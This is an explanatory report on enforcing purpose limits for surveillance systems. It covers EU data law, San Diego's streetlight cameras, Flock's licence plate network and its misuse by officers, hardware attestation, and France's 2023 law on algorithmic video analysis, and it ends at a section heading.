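# Enforcing purpose limits on AI surveillance systems through technical attestation

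## What purpose limits are and what a machine can prove about itself

Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation which collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The rule also applies to customer files and medical records, but it is especially hard to uphold for cameras because they record far more than their task requires. A camera that counts cars also films drivers, pedestrians and front doors. Once the operator (the body that runs the sensor, such as a police force, a city or a company) stores those pictures, it can use them for something else with almost no extra effort or expense.

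Laws forbid the second use and punish offenders if they are caught. Some engineers propose adding evidence from the device itself, such as a signed statement of the software it has loaded or a published design that an inspector can compare with the installed device.

### The rule in European law

The best-known purpose limit is in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. It therefore has to name a purpose beforehand, precisely enough that someone could later tell whether a use falls outside it. A further use can be compatible without serving the same purpose. The article accepts archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as further uses,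 provided the organisation adopts safeguards.

For most other new uses, Article 6(4) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* lays down a compatibility test. The controller, which is the GDPR's word for the body that decides why and how to process the data, must consider five things:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, including what people could reasonably expect;
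- the nature of the data;
- the consequences for the people concerned;
- the safeguards, such as encryption.

No single factor decides the matter, and the list is open.

Suppose a city mounts a camera over a crossing and declares that it may output only a count of pedestrians per minute, to time the traffic lights. Later the city wants to use the counts to decide which pavement to widen. The factors favor this use because the two purposes are closely linked, the data are only counts, and nobody is harmed. If the city instead wants to keep the pictures and search them for a shoplifter's face, every factor weighs against it. Many real requests fall between these cases, and the controller, which wants the new use, is the first to apply the test. A data protection authority or a court can overrule the controller, but only after learning of the matter.

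The test does not apply where the people concerned consent, or where EU or national law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including the prevention and prosecution of crime. Recital 50, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, reprinted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, adds that a controller has a legitimate interest in passing signs of a possible crime to the authorities, in individual cases or in several cases connected with the same crime, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. That wording fits a shop that hands over footage of a robbery much better than it fits a standing police feed from every camera in a city.

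### What police may do with data they already hold

When police process data to fight crime, they fall under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680), which each member state must write into its own law. Article 4 repeats the GDPR's purpose limit in nearly the same words and then loosens it. The same authority, or another one, may process the data for a different purpose within the directive's scope if EU or national law authorises it to do so and the processing is necessary and proportionate to the new purpose. The scope covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences and guarding against threats to public security.

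A force that filmed a junction to investigate a burglary can therefore reuse the footage to prosecute an unrelated assault, without going through the GDPR's five factors. Under Article 9, a use outside policing also needs authorisation in law, and the GDPR then normally applies. The strictness of the limit thus depends heavily on what national parliaments choose to authorise. EDRi's *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), an assessment by a network of European digital rights groups, criticises successive reforms that gave police more power without protections for rights to match. (The EU AI Act separately restricts certain police uses of AI, such as live face recognition in public places.)

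The EU has been debating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, since November 2025. The package addresses the purpose rule but has not yet changed it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* noted the next day that talks with the European Parliament were still to come. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that negotiations inside the Parliament had paused over divisions in its largest group, the EPP.

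The June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would change Article 5(1)(b) only narrowly. It keeps the core of the rule word for word. Research, archiving and statistics, which the present text treats as "not incompatible" with the original purpose, would become compatible with it, whatever Article 6(4) would otherwise require. The EU's data protection regulators support that clarification, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Law Enforcement Directive does not appear among the acts the draft would amend, so the rules on police reuse of data would stay the same.

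EDRi (2026) sees a larger danger in another part of the package, the Commission's proposed clause tying the training and operation of AI to "legitimate interest", a legal ground that needs no consent. EDRi argues that organisations could read the clause as a presumption that extensive reuse of data is lawful. The Council of the EU's June draft partly addresses this objection, since a controller relying on that ground would still have to satisfy every other GDPR principle, including purpose limitation. An operator that wanted to train a new detector on years of old street footage would test whether that requirement limits reuse in practice.

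### Function creep and San Diego's streetlights

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one for which its owners introduced it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it more tightly as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change is imperceptible because each extension looks like a small continuation of what the system already did, so no one stops to debate it, although the result is a different kind of system. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions treat creep as an exception, when the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems and creep is their normal way of working. A clear policy and an attentive regulator may be enough to stop creep if it is an occasional lapse, but if it is normal, a limit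 has to be hard to remove.

San Diego is the standard example. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on cameras in streetlights. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras, says the city's Sustainability Department pitched the project as a source of information on traffic and parking. The police did not realise for well over a year that some 3,000 streetlights contained cameras. In 2018 officers began using them to solve crimes. A 2020 report by the City of San Diego's attorney includes a streetlight image of the car of a suspect who shot three people at a restaurant on 6 November 2019. According to the report, the cameras could not read licence plates or recognise faces.

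The original purpose was broader than the story suggests. The City of San Diego's announcement, *"Smart Streetlights" to be Deployed in San Diego*, promised that 3,200 sensors would optimise parking and traffic and track air quality, but also "enhance public safety". Fortune's *GE, Intel, and AT&T Are Putting Cameras and Sensors* (2017), a Reuters report, mentioned microphones as well as cameras, and said that the manufacturer, General Electric, expected the tools to help pinpoint crime. A police lawyer could argue from these documents that there was no function creep. The GDPR, which does not bind San Diego, requires a *specified* purpose because one broad enough to include "public safety" excludes very little.

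Residents objected, civil rights groups and technologists formed a coalition, and by late summer 2020 the camera system was off. In 2022 the city adopted an ordinance requiring council approval for surveillance technology. It later installed 500 new streetlight cameras, this time intended for the police from the outset and combined with licence plate readers from the company Flock. On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end their use as well. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) reports that several members had changed their position amid growing concern about privacy and abuse by law enforcement. By noon the next day, according to PANA, every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. Images that police had already impounded remained in evidence.

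The remedy both times was to shut everything off. A city that wanted to keep the traffic counts but give up the police footage would need a way to show residents that it had done so.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement from a hardware component identifying the software a device has loaded. The verifier is the person or device that checks the statement. For the pedestrian counter, the exchange works as follows.

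1. **Measure.** Before the counting program starts, code that is already running computes a cryptographic hash of it, a fixed-length fingerprint, typically of 256 bits. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly write a second program with the same one. This hash is the measurement. A security chip stores it in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If R is the register's present value and P the next piece of software, the new value is H(R ‖ H(P)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The final value therefore depends on every piece loaded and on the order of loading.
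2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the camera cannot replay an answer recorded last year, when it still ran the right software.
3. **Sign.** The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a private key that is supposed never to leave it.
4. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the value that the developer has published for the approved counting program.

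A match with the published value is meaningful only if someone knows what software that value represents. The developer can publish the source code, but the camera runs a compiled file. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source into exactly the same file, hash it and get the same value. Without a reproducible build, residents learn only that the camera runs the file the vendor has named.

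Every later check rests on the root of trust, the component that the verifier has to trust. Here it includes the chip, its maker and the first code to run. An operator who owns the camera has years of unsupervised access in which to try to extract the private key, and with that key it can sign anything. The measurement describes the software only at the moment of loading, so an attacker who exploits a bug later leaves the register unchanged. If the address where the camera sends its output is stored in a file outside the measurement, an approved program can send data to an unapproved recipient. A tampered camera can also forward the nonce to an untampered one elsewhere and pass back that camera's answer, a problem that designs for cameras in particular have to address.

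Some processors include a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to that program. The counting program can run there, shielded from the camera's operating system, so the verifier has less software to trust, though it still has to trust the processor's maker.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and open hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The camera would first publish a commitment to a minute of video, a cryptographic value that fixes the video without disclosing it. It would then output the number 14 with a proof that it holds a video matching the commitment and that the published counting program, run on that video, yields 14. The verifier can check the proof mathematically without trusting the processor that did the counting, which is a major advantage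 over attestation. But the proof doesn't show where or when the video was recorded, so an operator could run the program on an old recording and still produce a valid proof. Preventing this requires the image sensor to sign what it captures, which means trusting a piece of hardware again. The proof also doesn't show whether a copy of the video was sent elsewhere.

Open hardware helps with the problem of copies. An open hardware device is one whose maker publishes the design files so that others can inspect, build or compare it. An inspector with the files for the pedestrian counter can open a unit and look for parts that should not be there, such as a microphone, a memory card, a second radio, or a wire that branches off between the lens and the processor. A signature from the main chip would not reveal that wire, because the chip's software never interacts with it. San Diego's police took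 more than a year to notice that the streetlights had cameras in them, and residents might have learned this from a published design. But inspection covers only the units that inspectors open, on the day they open them, and the inside of a modern chip is far harder to examine than a circuit board.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When an operator says that its camera "only counts people", it is making three claims at once, and the evidence for each is different.

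Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can both provide direct evidence that the declared program ran, but neither shows that the program works well. A program that counts people but misses those in wheelchairs will still pass attestation.

The claim that *nothing else received the data* is hard to establish because it is a negative. Attestation helps if the measured software controls every route out of the device, and physical inspection helps to show that no other route exists. A narrow output also helps, but it can still leak data. A count between 0 and 1,023 carries at most 10 bits of information, so one count a minute carries at most 14,400 bits a day, or about 1.8 kilobytes. That is too little for a usable stream of pictures, but a seven-character licence plate needs only about 36 bits, so a malicious program could hide roughly 400 plates a day in false counts. Ruling that out requires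 knowing which program ran, so the claim about recipients depends on the claim about the program.

Nothing inside the camera can prove that *the output was used only as declared*. Once the number 14 has left the device, no signature tracks how it is used. The traffic department can pass the counts to the police, who can use them to notice a crowd gathering outside a mosque or a union office. Controlling such uses requires older tools, namely laws, contracts, records of who looked at what, and people with the power to punish. A technical limit can still reduce what there is to misuse, since a list of counts is far less tempting than a video archive.

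San Diego's streetlights recorded video as designed, and police retrieved it without needing a hidden program. If the cameras had attested to their software every morning, the measurement would have matched every time. Detectives would have had no video to collect if the cameras had been built to discard each frame after counting, but the city never promised to build them that way.

### Five questions for every case

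Assessing a purpose limit means asking what the operator promised, what evidence there is that the operator keeps the promise, and who can check that evidence. A promise has to be narrow enough to break, and "smart city" is too broad. The evidence may be a policy document, a log, a signature or a proof, and it may support only one of the three claims. An audit log that only the police can read is very different from a measurement that any passer-by can request, even if both are accurate.

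Another question is who can change the rules. Software needs updates, and whoever approves the next measurement can turn a people counter into a face recogniser without invalidating any signature. Legislatures can also change a purpose limit by passing an exception. In San Diego the change began without any such decision, when police officers noticed that the cameras were there. The last question is what happened in practice, which may be nothing yet if the device exists only as a design. For a device on a street, the answer includes what people did with the output after it left the machine.

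## Flock's licence plate network and the search reason typed by an officer

The plate readers that San Diego voted to give up in November 2026 are part of a national network. Each one is a camera that reads, time-stamps and stores the plates of passing vehicles. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, has installed them since 2017 and leases them to police forces, homeowners' associations and shopping centres for about $3,000 per camera a year. It now has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). They record 20 billion scans a month, or roughly 5,500 per camera per day.

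San Diego declared a purpose for its streetlights once, when it bought them, whereas Flock's software prompts the officer who wants the data to enter a purpose for every search.

### How a search works

Each camera photographs every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plate and records the make, model, colour and any distinguishing marks, and the system uploads this data to cloud servers, as Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results* describes. An officer with a log-in can then search for a plate, or for any white minivan with bumper stickers, without needing a judge's approval.

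Each agency chooses whether to share its records, and most share them widely, often with a nationwide pool, so one officer's search can cover more than 6,000 camera networks. Every search leaves an entry in the log of each agency whose data it touched. Flock calls these logs network audits. According to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*, they are spreadsheets that list the time of the search, the number of networks and cameras searched, and the officer's stated reason. Until December 2025, they also listed the officer's name and the plate searched.

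The cameras collect the same data whatever the officer has in mind. Purpose enters the system only through the reason field.

### Contracts and state laws

Police departments agree in their contracts with Flock to use the tool only for "bona fide investigations" of crime. That excludes stalking, but each department decides how serious a crime must be to justify a nationwide search.

No federal law governs plate readers. The Washington Post reported that thirteen states require departments to audit their officers' searches and at least eight have made misuse a crime. Idaho has not made misuse a crime. A sheriff there searched for his wife's car several times a day and told the state that he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general brought no charges and later called the lack of such an offence a gap in the law.

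Some states also forbid particular purposes. Illinois, for example, bans using plate data for immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (May 2025) described a search log that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. It contained more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police across the country had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, had no contract with Flock and got its results by asking local officers. The searches ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*.

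Many of these officers had openly typed "immigration" or "ICE WARRANT". The Illinois ban had not stopped them, but the log made the breach visible. However, The Barbed Wire (2025) reported that some police agencies denied doing immigration work even though their own logged reason was "immigration". An outsider reading the spreadsheet could not tell whether the entry or the denial was accurate.

California's rules restrict who can receive plate data as well as why. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* found police there illegally sharing the data with agencies in other states, some of which were running searches for ICE. In an email to its Californian customers, Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged the out-of-state sharing and listed its changes. In March 2025 it switched off national lookup for every agency in the state, and in June it blocked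 agencies elsewhere from setting up new sharing links with Californian ones.

This limit is firmer than most of those that followed because the software enforces it using its existing record of which agency each account belongs to. But a Californian officer can still run a search as a favour to someone else and pass on the result.

### The keyword filters of 2025

Flock's next control was a filter that depends on the reason the officer types. If the reason contains a word linked to immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search skips every network where the filter is active. In June 2025, Flock began promoting the filter as a tool that would block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in states that protect reproductive health data. It applied the filter throughout California in July, and by November every police customer could turn it on.

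Officers soon found that they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" and get their results, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. The filter stopped only officers who truthfully entered a forbidden reason. This had some value, since a refusal might well have stopped a well-meaning officer who hadn't known of the ban, but an officer determined to search could enter a different reason.

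The design also discarded useful evidence. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) presents it as a virtue that the platform does not "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". If a search for a plate under "immigration" is blocked and someone searches for the same plate a minute later under "investigation", an auditor would want to see both attempts, because the second looks ordinary without a record of the first.

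Cleveland's filter failed in another way. The city had told residents that nobody could use its cameras for immigration enforcement, and had turned the filter on. Records then showed that agencies in Texas and Florida had run 163 immigration-related searches on its cameras between 28 December 2025 and 27 January 2026, according to Landes in *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards*. The city blamed an error by Flock involving misclassified fire department drones. It learned of the fault only because the searching officers had not disguised their purpose.

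### The offence menu and the thinner log

In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from a menu before any search. The menu is based on NIBRS, the categories that US police use to report crime statistics. According to Flock Safety, an officer who finds no suitable entry can pick "Other" but must then type a reason. The menu makes logs easier to count and compare, but the ACLU objects that it also gives officers a list of acceptable answers, whether or not the one they choose is accurate.

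Officers can also select purposes from the menu that camera owners may not welcome. In a January 2026 log from Ball State University in Indiana, 404 Media found 38 searches by Florida's wildlife conservation police under headings such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.". Each covered more than 5,000 networks. Florida had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers in a federal programme that gives local police immigration powers, so the searches may have been lawful and the stated reasons true. But a town that had shared its cameras to catch car thieves had probably never considered that Florida's wildlife police might use them for immigration enforcement. Flock said that it blocks immigration searches where the law forbids them and otherwise leaves the choice to its customers.

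While Flock was standardising the reasons, it also reduced what outsiders could learn from the logs. It let agencies remove search reasons and case numbers from their public reports. On 11 December it removed officers' names, plates and vehicle descriptions from the network audits, according to an officer's reply to a records request. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes the reply on Have I Been Flocked, a website that lets people check whether police have searched for their plates.

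Flock had a serious reason for the change. Several departments had released logs without blacking out the plates, which exposed millions of surveillance targets and many active investigations, as 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported. The detail that helps expose a stalker can also let a suspect learn that detectives are interested, or let an abuser learn where police have been looking for a victim. But people needed the plates to find themselves in the record. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, from the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, reports that a Milwaukee officer's alleged tracking of a partner and the partner's ex came to light only after the two looked themselves up on the site.

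Authorities have also advised police to be "as vague as permissible" in the reasons they give, and vague reasons were already common. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Wisconsin Examiner that one nationwide audit covered 11.4 million searches over six months, and that about 14.5% of them (some 1.65 million) had only the word "investigation" as the reason. Another 22,743 had only dots.

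### What officers searched for

The more specific entries show how far the uses have spread. EFF's *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (May 2026) analysed millions of logged searches. The school police in Buford, Georgia, whose district has about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district. These made up over half of the force's plate searches in that period, and three-quarters of its searches in the first three months of 2026. Some covered more than 5,800 networks across the country.

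A spokesperson for the district defended the practice, saying that its schools are in demand and that it has a continuing problem with residency fraud. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, had run 35 such searches in three months and, like the other force, had not hidden what they were doing. They told EFF that they had looked only into forms they believed to be false, and promised to document such searches better.

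EFF also found 26 agencies that had run searches over noise complaints, from house parties to loud exhausts, and several that had entered "employment" or "pre employment background" as a reason. Logged reasons can be misleading. The police chief of Davidson, North Carolina, said that "Employment Background" was an investigator's poor choice of words for a possible breach of a protective order, which had come up during a background check. EFF had to rely on the chief's explanation, since the log contained only the reason the investigator had typed.

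In much of this function creep, the reason the officer typed was accurate, but officers who used the system for stalking had reason to lie. In August 2026 The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them through Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, a former partner, that person's new partner or someone the officer wanted to meet. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week.

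According to published logs, a police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The chief died before trial. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an investigator's affidavit alleges that an officer used Flock to learn whether a girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. According to a criminal complaint, the officer admitted searching for her car and labelling the searches "welfare" checks. That label would have looked relatively benign to anyone skimming the log. The officer has pleaded not guilty.

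### What the logs caught

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, sees these cases as proof that the safeguards work, because audit logs helped investigators catch the officers. His argument has a good deal of merit. An officer who follows an ex-partner in a patrol car leaves no such record. Without the logs, nobody would have known about the searches for ICE or the school district's checks, and prosecutors would have had much less evidence against the stalkers.

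In April 2026, Flock added an automatic check called Audit Assistance, which looks for suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. It examines how officers use the system and ignores the reasons they type. Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Savannah's police department learned of misuse through the tool and fired six employees, four of them officers. They were accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. According to Flock, the department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after a similar alert.

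The ACLU points out that arrests alone cannot show how well the tool works. Without knowing how many officers misuse the system, no one can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. The known cases involve 46 officers, about one in 3,000 of the network's 140,000 active users. An investor in Flock called these cases "infinitesimally small", but they exclude any misuse that went undetected. An independent evaluator could test the tool by planting fake misuse in a sample of logs and counting how often the tool flagged it. Flock has declined to publish the tool's criteria because, it says, they would help offenders avoid detection, which is a fair reason to withhold them from officers but not from an evaluator.

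Someone also has to act on the alerts, which go to the agency's own administrator. In some towns that is the police chief. The Georgia chief's former girlfriend could not reasonably have asked the chief's department for the logs.

Police also use the network to solve crimes, and have used it in the search for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Flock reports that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars. Its figure of a million crimes a year is harder to interpret, because the company counts cases in which its technology assisted and does not say how many would have gone unsolved without it. Tokson (2026) notes in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that some studies suggest plate readers reduce car theft. None of this requires residency checks or national searches over loud music, so a working purpose limit would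 prevent few of these successes.

### The changes of August 2026

On 13 August, nine days after the stalking investigation appeared, Flock announced a broad revision. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out the main points:

- The default retention period falls from 30 days to seven. A new feature, Evidence Mode, lets detectives keep specific records longer for an active investigation.
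- Every police search will need a case code by the end of 2026. Officers can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.
- Audit Assistance, which about a third of agencies had adopted voluntarily, becomes compulsory by the same date. Flock also promised to suspend users automatically when their searches look abnormal.
- A city can choose the offence types for which outside agencies may search its cameras. It could allow stolen vehicles and violent crime, for example, and exclude immigration.

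The retention change could prevent the most misuse, since nobody can misuse a deleted record. If every customer adopted it, the number of stored scans would fall from about 20 billion to under 5 billion. Flock says that over 90% of searches without a full plate already take place within a week. But existing customers keep their current retention periods, and an agency can extend its period to as long as a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

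The ACLU, which recommends 48 hours, called the shorter seven-day default a possible step in the right direction and asked what Evidence Mode would preserve. Flock said in one statement that data would stay "when a search is tied to a case number". Every search will soon need a case number, so this would preserve the results of nearly all searches if taken literally. Langley's wording, in which detectives pick out specific records, is much narrower, and this difference matters more than the length of the default.

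The ACLU was harsher about the other changes. It regards offence limits as a repeat of the keyword filter, since the outside officer still chooses the offence, and it doubts that making a failed voluntary control compulsory will improve it. This seems too pessimistic about case codes. Entering a false code is riskier than entering "investigation", because a supervisor can open the case file and see whether the plate belongs there. An advocacy group found that fewer than 3% of searches in Joplin, Missouri, had any link to a criminal case. A compulsory code would at least give an auditor there somewhere to start.

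Flock made all these changes itself, and it could undo them. In 2025 Langley said it was not the company's job to "police the police", but by August 2026 he agreed that case numbers should be mandatory. EFF says nothing would stop Flock from reversing course if police began to move to a competitor. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the case-number rule but said the law should require it. By November 2026, more than 80 cities had cancelled plate reader contracts or declined to renew them, according to Tokson.

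### The Oklahoma ruling

A federal judge has questioned whether officers should be making these searches on their own authority. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed an SUV with California plates. According to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026), he followed it only because of the plates and ran them through Flock. The query returned more than 50 records of the car's movements over a month. Alaniz stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely, gave her a warning, and then held her until a police dog arrived. Officers found methamphetamine.

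Alaniz had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons for the search. According to Reason, the deputy had by then neither seen a violation nor gathered any evidence to justify an investigation. The log entry was complete, and no keyword filter would have flagged it. The lack of grounds came to light because a defendant challenged the evidence in court.

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for what counts as a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where police had followed one car with a radio beeper, the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The Court treated stored location data differently in *Carpenter* (2018), which concerned phone mast records, and in *Chatrie* (June 2026), which concerned Google's location history. In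 both cases, police could look back over movements that a company had recorded before anyone was a suspect.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill decided that Flock's database resembles the phone records more than the beeper. She wrote that the trouble begins when police can passively catalogue people's whereabouts over a long period and "use that information for any purpose whenever convenient". She held the warrantless query unconstitutional, ruled separately that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the stop, and excluded the evidence.

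The ruling is narrow and binds no other court. Hill also accepted that plate readers track people less precisely than phones do. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, stress that she relied on the facts of the case, which involved 30 days of history, over 50 sightings and several states. A judge might rule differently on a search of one city's cameras for the past week, so Flock's shorter retention period could also help it in court.

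Nearly every other court to consider the question has sided with the police, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma. A California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network the day after Hill's decision. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by 7 October the Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling. Appeals in other plate reader cases are before the Fourth, Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits, and any of these courts could set a rule for several states. In the Sixth Circuit case, police had identified a robbery suspect in Ohio by searching two databases for a type of car. EFF and the ACLU filed a brief in that case on 9 November asking the court to require a warrant (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant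 for ALPR Searches*).

### What attestation could add

A city currently relies on Flock's own screens and logs to tell whether its filter is on. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software is running, could give the city more independent evidence.

Flock's cameras could encrypt every record so that only one query program, running in a trusted execution environment on Flock's servers, could read it. The program would apply each city's limits on which offences justify a search, and write a log entry before releasing any result. A city could send the server a nonce, receive a signed measurement of the program, and compare it with the published value for a version that outside engineers had examined. Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox in 2026 to review its products. Such a review covers the software the reviewers saw, and attestation could show that the servers were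 still running that software.

The measurement would have to include the settings as well as the program. If Cleveland's problem was a wrong label in a configuration file, the program could have matched its published value while the 163 searches went through. Hashing each city's settings would let the city confirm that the expected rules were loaded, but someone would still have to notice that a rule misclassified a drone.

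A similar proof could cover deletion. The program could encrypt each day's scans under a separate key and destroy that key after seven days, leaving any stored copies unreadable. Attestation would show that the running program destroys its keys and never exports them. The hardware would also have to prevent an operator from restoring an older saved state in which the key still existed. The proof would still not cover results that officers had already downloaded or records held under Evidence Mode.

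Attestation would also let cities detect changes to the rules in Flock's software. If Flock kept data longer or dropped a field from the log, the software's measurement would change, and a city could stop sending data until it had examined the new version.

No such proof can show that the officer's stated reason is true. The reason is an input to the program, and proving that the program handled the word "welfare" correctly does not establish why the officer typed it. Sometimes the purpose remains in dispute even after everyone has seen the records. Langley has suggested that a Texas police search for a woman who had had an abortion was only for her safety, while 404 Media reported that the whole investigation was at the request of her abusive partner.

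Software can make it harder for an officer to lie about the reason for a search by comparing that reason with other records. It could check that the case number exists and that the plate appears in the case file. A lying officer would then have to falsify the file too, which leaves more evidence and may involve colleagues. A chief who controls the files could still falsify them. The check would not help in Buford, where the reason was true and the objection is to the purpose itself. The offence limit is the useful control in that case, provided that the cities sharing their cameras think to exclude school residency.

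A warrant would move the decision to someone outside the police. The query program could refuse to search historical data without a judge's digital signature naming the plate and the period, and attestation could prove to any city that the program always enforced this rule. Officers can mislead judges too, but they have to do so under oath and give specifics. A Flock spokesman told The Washington Post that the company is not "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant", though checking a signature is technically not much harder than checking a case code. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, raised the stronger objection that officers usually need plate data quickly and that waiting for a judge could delay their response to an active threat. An emergency override would meet that need, but it would let the officer declare the emergency.

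## France's law on AI analysis of surveillance video

Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics set in advance what software could look for in live surveillance video, where, on whose behalf and until when. In Flock's network, by contrast, the purpose of a search is whatever the officer types.

Cities such as Nice and Marseille had already bought video analysis software without a clear legal basis. In July 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, concluded that only a specific law could authorise police to use it in public places. Article 10 therefore clearly permitted such software for the first time, while also limiting it.

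### The terms of Article 10

According to the evaluation required by the law, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), operators could analyse live images only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events. These events had to be particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety because of their size or circumstances. The cameras had to be at the venue, near it, or on the public transport and roads serving it.

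A decree of 28 August 2023 listed the eight situations that the software could flag:

- an abandoned object;
- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- excessive crowd density;
- the start of a fire.

The law forbade anything not on the list. The software could flag a suitcase, for example, but not search for its owner. Article 10 also banned facial recognition, other biometric identification and automated links to other databases of personal data.

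An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, and a human had to stay in control throughout. Alerts at SNCF, the national railway, listed only the camera, date, time and type of event, so staff had to find the suspicious object in the picture themselves. SNCF preferred this because it kept the software from swaying staff, but RATP, the Paris transport operator, would have liked the object outlined on the screen.

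Each deployment needed a permit from the prefect, the state's local representative, and each permit lasted up to a month. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld Article 10 on 17 May 2023 in view of these safeguards. It added that a prefect must end a deployment at once when the reasons for it no longer apply, although the law said only that the prefect "may" do so.

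The trial was to expire on 31 March 2025, and a committee with an independent president was to give Parliament an evaluation three months earlier. Half of the committee consisted of members of parliament, a mayor and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties, and the other half represented the software's users, including the police and transport operators.

Because of the law's narrow wording, SNCF and RATP cancelled tests planned for 2024 under Prevent, a European project to trace the owners of abandoned bags by features such as the colour of their clothes. In June 2024 an emergency judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a request from Veesion, whose software looks for shoplifters' gestures. CNIL had found the product unlawful, and the judge noted that catching shoplifters did not serve the security of events.

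However, the committee heard that some local authorities were still using unlawful software. The département of Loire-Atlantique had installed a system on the Saint-Nazaire bridge and was contesting the prefecture's objection in court. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, reported in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that Veesion's product was still widespread in shops in September 2026.

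The list also covered some matters that had little to do with terrorism. Entering a forbidden area triggers an alert whatever the person's reason, and SNCF's software flagged people who had gone there to urinate. The committee accepted that operators could incidentally use alerts to catch offenders or ease the flow of passengers, as long as the system's main purpose remained physical safety.

### What the software detected

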